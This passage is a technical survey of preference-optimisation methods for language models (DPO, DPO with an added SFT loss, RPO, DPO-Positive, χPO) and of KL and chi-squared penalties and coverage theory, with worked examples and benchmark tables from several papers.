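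A third explanation is that a model cannot set every response's probability separately. Song and colleagues describe a policy with three responses in which the second logit is always the average of the other two. All three responses start at a probability of one third. The first is the best, but the training data contain only a preference for the second over the third. To raise the second above the third, training has to raise the first even more. When each logit is 1 higher than the next, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The preferred response has become less likely, but the policy has improved because the best response has become more likely.

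The same mechanism can make the policy worse. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, consider three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and logits that must equal θ, −θ and 0, with θ = 0 in the reference. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to make the first more likely, which makes the second, the best of the three, less likely. At β = 2, θ ends up close to 0.5, the probability of the best response falls from 0.33 to 0.19, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. This happens even with unlimited data, exact optimisation and a reference that covers every response equally. If most comparisons were between the first and second responses, θ would fall and the average reward would rise. RLHF with an accurate reward model would not make this policy worse than the reference,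 because it would maximise the average reward directly.

To address this, Gopalan and colleagues add variables to the loss that absorb the part of the reward the policy cannot express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects. The model answered 39.3% correctly after training with their method, 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. This suggests that the restriction matters in real models, although the extra variables may also help in other ways.

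### When the fall does harm

For responses sampled from the reference, the average change in log-probability is exactly −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. If the preferred responses are typical of the reference, their average log-probability must fall too. Song and colleagues think it more realistic that the reference produced both responses in each pair. In that case, the average over both must fall, but the average over the preferred ones can still rise.

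Whether the fall in the preferred responses' probability matters depends on which responses gain probability instead. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the main gains were in harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". As in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the log-probability of the preferred responses is a poor warning sign on its own, and developers need to look at what the policy writes after training.

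Razin and colleagues used DPO to train chat models to refuse unsafe requests, but the models refused less often afterwards. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a refusal counted as better than a compliant answer. Because the models already refused most requests, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and a second model picked the better one in those cases. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

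Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses avoided the drop and raised refusal rates instead. Adding an SFT loss on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

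## Adding a supervised loss to preference training

The SFT loss that stopped Razin and colleagues' chat models from refusing less often is one of several supervised losses that developers add to preference training. In the most common version, the loss for a preference pair is

loss = −log σ(m) − α · log π(y_w|x),

where the first term is the DPO loss and α is the weight of the SFT loss. The extra term costs almost nothing, because DPO already computes π(y_w|x). Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model for 6 hours 12 minutes with it and 6 hours 10 minutes without it.

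### What the loss imitates

InstructGPT's extra loss trained the model to predict pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues found that adding this loss worked better than raising the KL coefficient, which lowered the reward and didn't fully reverse the drop in benchmark results caused by reinforcement learning. Pretraining text contains no information about which answers people prefer, so this kind of supervised loss mainly protects general abilities.

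DPO+SFT trains the policy to imitate the preferred response in each pair. Iterative reasoning preference optimisation, which Pang and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies DPO+SFT over several rounds, pairing the model's own correct solutions with its incorrect ones. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), from the same year, combines an SFT loss on the preferred response with a term that compares the odds, π/(1 − π), of the two responses. It has no reference policy, so only the SFT loss anchors the policy.

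A third option is to imitate samples from the reference policy. In RPO, Liu and colleagues allow the baseline policy π_base to be any distribution that the preference data cover well. They mention the initial model's responses as one choice, but their chat experiments imitate the preferred responses. Their loss weights the SFT term by ηβ, which corresponds to α in the formula above.

The abbreviation RPO also stands for relative preference optimisation and reward-aware preference optimisation, which use different losses, and some software uses it for the method of Pang and colleagues.

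### A KL divergence in the other direction

The average SFT loss equals a forward KL divergence plus a constant, and that constant is the entropy of the distribution that supplies the imitated responses. With q for this distribution,

−Σ q(y|x) · log π(y|x) = Σ q(y|x) · log[q(y|x) / π(y|x)] − Σ q(y|x) · log q(y|x) = KL(q‖π) + H(q).

For example, if q gives two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the policy gives each 0.5, the SFT loss is 0.69, of which 0.50 is entropy and 0.19 is divergence.

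The KL penalty uses the opposite order, so it increases more when the policy starts to favour a response that was very rare under the reference. In the earlier example, where a one-in-a-million response rose to a tenth of the probability, the KL divergence was 1.06 nats, while an SFT loss on reference samples would rise by only 0.11. If the response had been a million times rarer under the reference, the KL divergence would be 2.44 nats, but the SFT loss would still rise by 0.11.

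The SFT loss also pulls the policy towards q, which may differ from the reference. If q is the reference, the loss is lowest when the policy has not changed. If q is the distribution of preferred responses, the loss is lowest when the policy matches that distribution, which can be far from the reference. The distance depends on how developers built the reference. Cho and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on the preferred responses from the same preference data, so the SFT loss repeated earlier training. Liu and colleagues started from models fine-tuned on other datasets, so their SFT loss also trained the policy on responses from a new source.

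Preference datasets often contain only one preferred response per prompt. In the training loss, q then gives that response a probability of 1, so q has zero entropy and the loss keeps falling until the policy has memorised the response.

### The direction that the SFT term adds

For a single pair, DPO pushes the log-probabilities of the two responses in opposite directions with equal strength, β · σ(−m). Adding the SFT loss changes the gradient to

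−[β · σ(−m) + α] · ∇log π(y_w|x) + β · σ(−m) · ∇log π(y_l|x).

The combined loss now pushes the preferred response up more strongly than it pushes the rejected one down. As the margin m grows, σ(−m) and the DPO part of the gradient shrink towards zero, but α stays constant. The SFT loss therefore supplies most of the gradient late in training.

The earlier example, in which response a beat response b, and response c never appeared in the data, shows the effect. The table gives the direction and size of the push on each logit for β = 0.1 and α = 0.05, assuming the three responses have independent logits. In the last two rows, b has lost almost all its probability.

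| Policy: a, b, c | DPO push on a, b, c | SFT push on a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 (reference) | +0.050, −0.050, 0 | +0.028, −0.023, −0.005 |
| 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0 | +0.025, 0, −0.025 |
| 0.01, 0, 0.99 | 0, 0, 0 | +0.050, 0, −0.050 |

DPO makes no further correction in the last two rows, even though c, the worst response, has at least half the probability. The SFT loss still moves probability from c to a.

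Responses outside the data also gain probability in real models. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, used DPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model on five correct and five incorrect answers to 11 × 12. The correct answers became more likely, but so did the answer that had been most probable before training, which was in neither set.

Jian and colleagues also derive a formula for the effect of one small DPO step, which shows how large α must be to stop the preferred response from losing probability. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The DPO step changes log π(y_w|x) in proportion to β · σ(−m) · (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l), which is negative when the gradients are similar and g_l is the larger. The SFT loss adds α · ‖g_w‖², so the preferred response gains probability if

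α > β · σ(−m) · (g_w·g_l / ‖g_w‖² − 1).

If g_w·g_l is 1.5 times ‖g_w‖² and β is 0.1, the threshold at the start of training is 0.025. For the same gradients, the threshold falls as the margin grows. The condition covers only one pair's update, but in a real run, updates for other pairs also change π(y_w|x).

### Where the combined loss leads

In the example with a, b and c, adding an SFT loss on a leaves π(a) = 1 as the only minimum for every positive α. If the SFT loss instead imitates the reference, it penalises any change from the reference probabilities, so the minimum is different. The table compares the two losses at β = 0.1.

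| What the SFT loss imitates | a, b, c at the optimum | KL from reference | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, any α above 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reference samples, α = 0.1 | 0.87, 0.03, 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Reference samples, α = 1 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

Imitating the reference leaves c at exactly its original probability, so it prevents the drift towards unseen responses but cannot remove a bad response that the reference already produces. Imitating the preferred response removes c and gives the highest reward, but the resulting policy is further from the reference than the other two.

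That policy also gives the same response to a prompt every time. This does no harm if the prompt has only one good answer, but a request for a poem would always produce the same poem. Training on several preferred responses to the same prompt would preserve some variety, because the SFT loss is lowest when the policy produces them in the same proportions as the data. Training on a large dataset usually stops long before the policy memorises each answer, so how much variety is lost depends on the weight on the SFT loss and the length of training.

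### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference. With ρ_w and ρ_l for the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, its loss is

−log σ(β · [log ρ_w − log ρ_l − λ · max(0, −log ρ_w)]).

When ρ_w is at least 1, the last term is zero and the loss equals DPO's. Below 1, the term becomes a penalty, and the gradient with respect to the preferred response's log-probability is 1 + λ times as large as the gradient for the rejected one. At λ = 5, the value Cho and colleagues took from the original work, it is six times as large.

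Suppose that training halves the probability of the preferred response and cuts that of the rejected response to an eighth of its initial value. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63 even though the preferred response has become less likely, whereas the DPO-Positive loss rises to 0.80.

This protection is limited, however. If the preferred response is at half its reference probability, the DPO-Positive loss drops below its starting value once the rejected response falls below 1/64 of its reference probability. The loss then approaches zero as the rejected response's probability does. Cho and colleagues therefore argue that DPO-Positive has the same fault as DPO, because a policy can minimise the loss without making the preferred response likely.

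They tested this with a small network that had four possible responses to each of four prompts, with two of the responses outside the preference data. On two prompts, DPO and DPO-Positive failed to suppress some of these unseen responses. DPO-Positive kept the preferred responses from becoming less likely but barely raised their probability on one prompt. DPO+SFT raised the probability of the preferred responses and suppressed the unseen ones.

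### The RPO experiments

Liu and colleagues tested RPO by repeating the training of two public chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma, whose developers had used DPO. For the beta series, the reference was a Mistral model fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues, and the preference data covered about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The gemma series used a Gemma model as the reference and a smaller mixture of preference datasets. Within each series, the DPO and RPO runs differed only in that RPO added an SFT loss on preferred responses, with η = 0.005.

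By the paper's formula, the SFT coefficient at the start of training is 0.005β, a hundredth of DPO's 0.5β. The two become equal only when the margin m reaches about 5.3. The paper's table of settings contradicts the text, giving "eta" as 0.01 for one series and 0.05 for the other. Those figures are probably the values of β.

In both series, the preferred responses had a clearly higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence that RPO reduces overoptimisation. But the SFT loss directly trains the model to raise this log-probability, so the result mainly shows that the added loss had its intended effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that this probability can also fall as answers improve, so the quality of the answers is a better test.

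For that test, the models answered 200 held-out prompts and GPT-4 compared the answers, with their order randomised. Liu and colleagues kept 150 prompts after discarding unusable judgements. RPO scored 56.0% against DPO in the beta series and 54.0% in the gemma series.

With 150 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true win rates could plausibly be from 48% to 64% and from 46% to 62%. Both ranges include 50%, as does the range for the two series combined. Detecting a true win rate of 56% with 80% probability would take about 540 prompts. The sample is still large enough to show that both methods improved on the reference. In the beta series, RPO beat the reference 79.0% of the time and DPO beat it 77.3% of the time. In the gemma series, the figures were 71.7% and 67.3%.

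Liu and colleagues also used two public benchmarks. MT-Bench has questions in eight fields, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers over GPT-4's on 805 questions, and a length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) |
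|---|---|---|---|
| Beta: reference | 5.088 | 7.19 | 4.69 |
| Beta: released Zephyr | 7.200 | 13.20 | 10.99 |
| Beta: DPO | 7.278 | 21.15 | 17.27 |
| Beta: RPO | 7.381 | 23.28 | 21.01 |
| Gemma: reference | 7.266 | 8.35 | 4.61 |
| Gemma: released Zephyr | 7.719 | 14.78 | 12.14 |
| Gemma: DPO | 7.688 | 15.36 | 13.69 |
| Gemma: RPO | 7.916 | 15.51 | 13.85 |

RPO has the highest score in every column. On AlpacaEval, it leads DPO by 2 to 4 points in the beta series but by less than 0.2 points in the gemma series. Zephyr's developers also used DPO on the same kind of data, yet their released model scores 8 points lower than Liu and colleagues' own DPO model on the length-controlled measure. The difference between two DPO runs can therefore be several times as large as the difference between DPO and RPO. The experiments compare only finished models, so they do not show whether RPO delays the point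 at which quality starts to fall.

### How large the weight should be

Cho and colleagues argue that no weight on the supervised loss works well, because a small one leaves DPO's fault in place and a large one dominates training. They plotted the combined loss for one pair of responses with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. At weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the plots looked like DPO's, with low loss wherever the rejected response was unlikely. At 1, the loss clearly favoured raising the preferred response's probability, and at 10 it favoured almost nothing else.

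The plots show how strongly the loss pushes the probabilities in each direction, but they don't show its minimum. That minimum is the same for all four weights, with the preferred response at probability 1 and the rejected one at 0. A small weight corrects DPO's fault slowly, so the correction may come too late in a short run.

To test the effect of long training, Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, with α = 1, β = 0.1 and a learning rate at least 50 times that of their main experiments. DPO+SFT pushed the probability of the preferred responses towards 1. Its KL divergence from the reference reached 347, close to DPO's 372 and above DPO-Positive's 240. Asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the DPO+SFT model produced a long string of meaningless fractions. This is an extreme test of memorisation, but it confirms that an SFT loss on preferred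 responses does not keep a policy near its reference.

Cho and colleagues' own method, bounded DPO, had the lowest divergence, at 177. Its loss replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's, so lowering the response's probability further soon has little effect on the loss. For a single pair, though, they prove that the loss's optimum also gives the preferred response a probability of 1. The lower divergence must therefore come from the path that training takes rather than from the optimum.

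Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback separately with weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A weight of 0.03 gave the best AlpacaEval result, and they report scores only for that weight. Their own method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), ignores the reference on pairs where the reference favours the rejected response. It is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method, also called HyPO.

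The table gives the results of both papers as percentages. IFEval tests whether a model follows 541 precise instructions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The agreement rate is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

| Test | DPO | DPO+SFT | DPO-Positive | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho: IFEval, 0.5B model | 25.25 | 25.95 | 26.46 | 27.15 |
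| Cho: IFEval, 7B model | 72.73 | 73.53 | 72.46 | 74.28 |
| Cho: GSM8K, 0.5B model | 27.45 | 26.91 | 29.04 | 29.95 |
| Yuan: AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 24.3 | 26.1 | not tested | 28.8 |
| Yuan: AlpacaEval, raw | 21.9 | 21.9 | not tested | 28.5 |
| Yuan: agreement rate | 55.9 | 56.3 | not tested | 60.4 |

Adding the SFT loss changed the scores by between −0.5 and +1.8 points. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, and with 541 instructions a gain of 0.7 or 0.8 points is well within sampling error. ORPO, which they also tested on the smaller model, scored 25.81% on IFEval, close to DPO+SFT. Yuan and colleagues chose the weight on the same benchmark they report, which should favour DPO+SFT, yet its raw win rate did not improve. However, each group was testing a rival method of its own, and Cho and colleagues trained DPO+SFT only with α = 1.

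These weights are not directly comparable, because software may sum the SFT loss over a response's tokens or average it. Yuan and colleagues stopped at 0.5 because the weighted SFT loss then roughly equalled the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss always starts at 0.69, so the unweighted SFT loss must have been about 1.4. This must be an average per token, because the total loss for a response of several hundred tokens would normally be in the hundreds. For a 300-token response, a weight of 0.03 on the average equals a weight of 0.0001 on the total.

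Whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens also affects the claim that the SFT loss dominates training. Cho and colleagues calculate that at α = 1 and β = 0.1, the SFT gradient on the preferred response is at least ten times DPO's. This is correct if the loss is summed, as in their formula. If it were averaged over 300 tokens, the SFT gradient would start at about a fifteenth of DPO's and overtake it only after the margin had grown. Equal losses do not imply equal gradients, because DPO's initial loss is the same for every β while its initial gradient is proportional to β.

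Jian and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on the task. On GSM8K, DPO reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter model from 44.3% to 35.4%. Adding an SFT loss to DPO helped modestly on GSM8K but did not consistently help on UltraFeedback. Their alternative method penalises the SFT loss only when it exceeds the value that a further step of supervised training would reach. This method raised accuracy on GSM8K to 49.3%, but it also penalises the size of the gradients and updates the model's weights in two separate groups, so the gain may not come from the new form of the SFT loss.

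## Data coverage and why a KL penalty understates uncertainty

If the reference policy wrote the responses in the reward model's training data, a penalty for moving away from that policy can serve as a proxy for uncertainty about the reward, provided that the penalty grows as fast as the uncertainty. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which studies learning from a fixed dataset, measure this uncertainty with a coverage coefficient. The KL divergence can stay small while this coefficient becomes very large.

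### Coverage and reward error

The coverage coefficient of a policy is its average density ratio over its own responses:

C^π = E_π[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

A low coverage coefficient means good coverage. The coefficient equals 1 for the reference policy and is larger for every other policy. For a policy that always gives the same response, it equals 1 divided by the reference's probability of giving that response, so it is 100 if the reference produces the response 1% of the time.

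The coefficient C^π limits how much reward errors can grow when the policy changes. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the reference's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average absolute error on the responses of any policy π is at most √(C^π) · ε. Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, so the formal versions of this bound apply to the error in the reward difference between a response from π and one from the reference.

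In the earlier example of a mis-scored response, the reward model was wrong by 5 on a response with a reference probability of 0.01, so ε² = 0.25 and ε = 0.5. At β = 2, the optimal policy has a coefficient of 1.9, the bound is 0.69 and the actual average error is 0.52. At β = 1, the coefficient is 32, the bound is 2.83 and the actual average error is 2.82.

The χ² divergence is almost the same quantity as the coverage coefficient. The divergence is half the average of (ρ − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, where ρ is the density ratio, and expanding the square gives C^π = 1 + 2χ². The table uses the same three changes that illustrated the KL divergence.

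| Change in the two probabilities | KL(π‖π_ref) | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 to 0.5, 0.5 | 0.51 | 2.8 |
| 0.999999, 0.000001 to 0.9, 0.1 | 1.06 | 10,001 |
| 0.5, 0.5 to 0.999, 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.0 |

The KL divergence doubles from the first row to the second, while the coefficient grows 3,600-fold. A KL penalty is therefore only about twice as large for the second change as for the first, although the reward error could be 60 times as large.

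### Covering one policy or every policy

No algorithm is guaranteed to find the best response if the data rarely contain it. Theorists therefore choose a comparator policy and ask how much data an algorithm needs to train a policy that performs nearly as well. Under a single-policy guarantee, that amount depends on the comparator's coverage coefficient, whereas under an all-policy guarantee it depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the model could represent.

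Suppose the reference gives one response a probability of 0.5 and another one in a million. A policy that always gives the common response has a coefficient of 2, while one that always gives the rare response has a coefficient of a million. A modest dataset is enough to compete with the common response under a single-policy guarantee, but not under an all-policy guarantee, because the algorithm might overestimate the rare response's reward and choose it.

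If training picks the policy with the highest estimated reward, that policy's true reward falls short of the comparator's by at most the amount the reward model underestimates the comparator plus the amount it overestimates the trained policy. The first error is small if the data cover the comparator well. The second is harder to bound because the trained policy isn't known in advance, and training favours policies whose reward is overestimated. Without further precautions, bounding it requires data that cover every policy well.

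A pessimistic algorithm corrects this overrating by judging each policy by the least favourable reward that the data allow. If one response has an estimated reward of 0.80 ± 0.05 and another has 0.82 ± 0.40, the algorithm compares 0.75 with 0.42 and picks the first. As long as these margins are wide enough, the algorithm never overrates the policy it picks, and all that matters is how well the data cover the comparator.

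Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, treat a single-policy guarantee as a certificate of robustness to overoptimisation. The guarantee holds for every comparator, including the reference policy, whose coverage coefficient is 1, so the trained policy cannot end up much worse than its starting point. They argue that overoptimisation happens because algorithms use the preference data badly, rather than because the data contain too little information.

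### Why on-policy samples reduce the coverage needed

A KL penalty is not fully pessimistic, but it constrains the policy more than DPO's loss does. Song and colleagues compare the two when all the responses in the data come from the reference policy. Their guarantee for DPO requires global coverage, which is a limit on the density ratio between any possible policy and the reference for every response. DPO's shortfall in performance is then at most proportional to that limit times the typical error of the implicit reward. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee, because nothing limits the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference.

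RLHF limits the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, so only the density ratios possible within that distance matter. The largest of these can never exceed the global limit and may be far below it, so RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's. This argument requires a bounded reward model, because RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if the model could assign an unlimited score to an unseen response, but developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

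Song and colleagues also tested HyPO, their combination of DPO with an on-policy KL penalty, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO raised the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 26.0% to 28.4% but lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75. HyPO raised the win rate to 30.7% and left the MT-Bench score almost unchanged at 8.09.

Limiting the KL divergence still allows very large density ratios. At a divergence of K nats, a response with probability p under the policy can have a ratio of about exp(K/p). For 1 nat and a probability of 0.1, that is about 22,000. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that the ratios within the allowed distance are reasonably small. They conjecture that data covering only the comparator policy would not be enough for RLHF, because KL is too weak to produce pessimism.

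### Replacing KL with χ²

Huang and colleagues penalise the χ² divergence instead, which amounts to subtracting βC/2 from the reward, where C is the coverage coefficient. The reward model can overrate a policy by at most √C · ε. After the penalty, at most ε²/(2β) of this error remains, however large C is, because C grows faster than √C. A KL penalty cannot cancel the error in this way, because the KL divergence can be small when √C is large. In the second row of the table above, √C is 100 while the KL divergence is only 1.06.

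Up to constant factors, the shortfall against a comparator with coefficient C is then at most

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β.

The middle term arises because the penalty also applies to the comparator, and the last is the overoptimisation that remains. With ε = 0.1 and C = 4, setting β to ε/√C = 0.05 makes each of the three terms 0.2. Making β ten times larger raises the middle term to 2, and making it ten times smaller raises the last term to 2.

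Developers could train against this objective with an ordinary reward model and PPO. Huang and colleagues also analyse that version, using a modified, bounded penalty. Their main algorithm, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), needs no separate reward model because it repeats DPO's derivation with a different divergence.

Many divergences have the form Σ π_ref · f(ρ) for some convex function f. Maximising the average reward minus β times such a divergence, and setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, gives

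r(x, y) = β · f′(ρ) + a constant for each prompt.

For KL, f(ρ) is ρ · log ρ and f′(ρ) is log ρ + 1, which leads to DPO. For χ², f(ρ) is ½(ρ − 1)² and f′(ρ) is ρ − 1. Solving for ρ can then give a negative number for a low-scoring response. The true optimum sets such a response's probability to zero, and its density ratio no longer reveals its reward. Adding the KL divergence to the χ² divergence prevents this, because log ρ falls without limit as ρ approaches zero. The derivatives add up to

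φ(ρ) = ρ + log ρ,

and the loss for a preference pair becomes

−log σ(β · [φ(ρ_w) − φ(ρ_l)]),

with the difference inside σ clipped to between −2R and 2R, where the true reward lies between 0 and R.

The log ρ term soon dominates when a response becomes less likely than under the reference, so the loss behaves much like DPO's, but ρ dominates when a response becomes more likely. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer one response, β is 0.1 and the rejected response keeps its reference probability. DPO's loss is lowest when the preferred response is about a million times as likely as under the reference, and χPO's when it is 12 times as likely.

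The same formulas limit every density ratio at the optimum. The ratios average 1 over the reference's responses, so at least one is at most 1. Under KL, the logarithms of any two ratios differ by at most R/β, so no ratio exceeds exp(R/β). Under the mixed penalty, the values of φ differ by at most R/β, so no ratio exceeds 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,026 under KL and 11 under the mixed penalty. Halving β to 0.05 raises them to about 485 million and 21.

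### What the theorem requires

With n preference pairs and β suited to the comparator, χPO's shortfall in true reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

C is the comparator's coverage coefficient and |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that both responses in every pair come from the reference policy. It also assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy under the mixed penalty, and that the implicit rewards of any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V.

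Quadrupling the data halves the bound. The bound's factor of e^(2R) rises from about 7.4 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley-Terry model, under which near-unanimous preferences carry little information about the size of a large reward gap. The best β depends on C, which developers do not know. Choosing β without using C still gives a guarantee, but the bound then grows in proportion to C instead of √C.

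The problem is harder when preferences do not come from a single scale of quality, for example when they are cyclic. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then have a single-policy guarantee, even if only two preference models are possible and the target policy's density ratios never exceed 2.

For language models, the theorem is more useful for comparing penalties than for predicting how much data to collect. By Jensen's inequality, the coverage coefficient is at least exp(KL). HyPO's smaller summarisation model ended training with a KL divergence of 27 nats from its reference, so its coefficient is at least 500 billion. A bound that grows with the square root of this number is too loose to be useful for any realistic dataset.

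### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the penalties with an example that has no prompt and four responses, here called ordinary, good, bad and poor. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/(2n), 1/(2n) and (n − 2)/(2n), where n is the number of preference pairs. Their true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The learner considers two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the good and bad responses. If neither of these rare responses appears in the data, both reward functions fit equally well and the learner may pick the wrong one.

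With n = 100, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.49, and about 13% of datasets contain neither rare response. The policy that always gives the good response has a coverage coefficient of 200, so no algorithm could reliably find it from 100 pairs. The policy that always gives the ordinary response has a coefficient of 2, which makes it a fair comparator.

Suppose the learner picks the wrong reward function and uses a KL penalty with β = 1/(2 log n) = 0.109. The factor exp(r/β) is 100 for the ordinary response, 10,000 for the bad one and 1 for the other two. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives weights of 50 for the ordinary response, 50 for the bad one, and 0.005 and 0.49 for the others, so the bad response gets about half the probability.

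Under χPO with β = 1/√n = 0.1, φ(ρ) must equal 10 times the learned reward, minus a constant of 2.51 that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for ρ gives 1.87 for the ordinary response, 5.74 for the bad one and 0.076 for the others.

| Policy (n = 100) | Ordinary | Good | Bad | Poor | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.490 | 0.255 |
| KL, β = 0.109 | 0.498 | 0.000 | 0.498 | 0.005 | 0.249 |
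| KL, β = 0.217 | 0.834 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.418 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.934 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.467 |
| Always ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

At β = 0.109, the KL policy is slightly worse than the reference. It also gives less probability to both responses that appear in the data, which is another way DPO can make preferred responses less likely. χPO nearly doubles the probability of the ordinary response, and its shortfall against always giving that response is 0.033. As n grows, this shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, while the KL policy's shortfall stays near 0.25 if β is still set to 1/(2 log n).

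A larger β fixes the KL policy's problem in this example. At β = 1/log n (0.217 for n = 100), its shortfall is 1/(√n + 2), which is larger than χPO's but also shrinks like 1/√n. To show that tuning β is not always enough, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which the ordinary response leads the others by only log 2/(2 log n), or 0.075 for n = 100. A β large enough to keep the bad response rare on the first prompt is too large to make full use of the small lead on the second. The KL policy's shortfall therefore shrinks no faster than 1/log n for any β, so halving it could require squaring the number of pairs, whereas χPO needs only four times as many.

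RLHF would choose the same policy as DPO in this construction, because it maximises the same learned reward with the same penalty. The result therefore supports Song and colleagues' conjecture about RLHF. Adding an SFT loss on the reference's responses does not help either.

The case against KL is weaker if developers want to stay near the reference for its own sake and judge a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) studies this goal and proves that a pessimistic algorithm needs only single-policy coverage. The number of examples it needs grows as 1/gap rather than 1/gap², where the gap is the shortfall developers will accept. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) also describes single-policy coverage as necessary and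 sufficient.

Even for this goal, a KL penalty does not replace pessimism. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), the known fast guarantees without pessimism either require coverage of every policy or contain a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β. By contrast, the 2025 analysis needs neither pessimism nor a coverage condition when the goal's penalty is an f-divergence with strongly convex f, such as χ².

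### χPO on summarisation

Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. For 512 prompts, GPT-4o compared the trained model's summaries with those in the supervised dataset. The table shows win rates averaged over three random seeds, with standard errors.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
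| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With the standard settings in the first row, the two methods perform about equally well. χPO does better when β is too small or training goes on too long. χPO does not eliminate overoptimisation, since four passes at β = 0.05 took it from 56.5% to 48.0%.

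Using the same β for both methods favours χPO, because its penalty adds a χ² term to DPO's KL term. χPO stayed much closer to the reference than DPO did. The experiment shows that χPO tolerates a poor choice of β, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO. DPO with a β above 0.05 might also have degraded less over four passes.

The practical algorithm also differs from the one in the theorem. A small change in a response's log-probability changes φ by 1 + ρ times as much, and ρ can be very large for a whole response, so training was sometimes unstable. Huang and colleagues clipped the logarithm of the ratio term at 20. They also searched over the weight of the KL term and over replacing ρ in φ with a power such as ρ^(1/4), which penalises large ratios less than χ² does but more than KL does. Judging by the reported settings, only the two-pass run at β = 0.05 used the full χ² penalty. They did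 not run a comparable search for DPO.

### Pessimism without knowing who wrote the data

χPO uses the reference's probabilities to judge how much data there is about a response. But many preference datasets come from other models. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, demonstrate the problem with three responses. The data contain the best one 93% of the time, but the reference gives it a probability of only 0.00025. Judged by the data, always giving that response has a coverage coefficient of 1.08. Judged by the reference, the coefficient is 4,000, so χPO treats the response's high reward as unreliable and picks a worse one.

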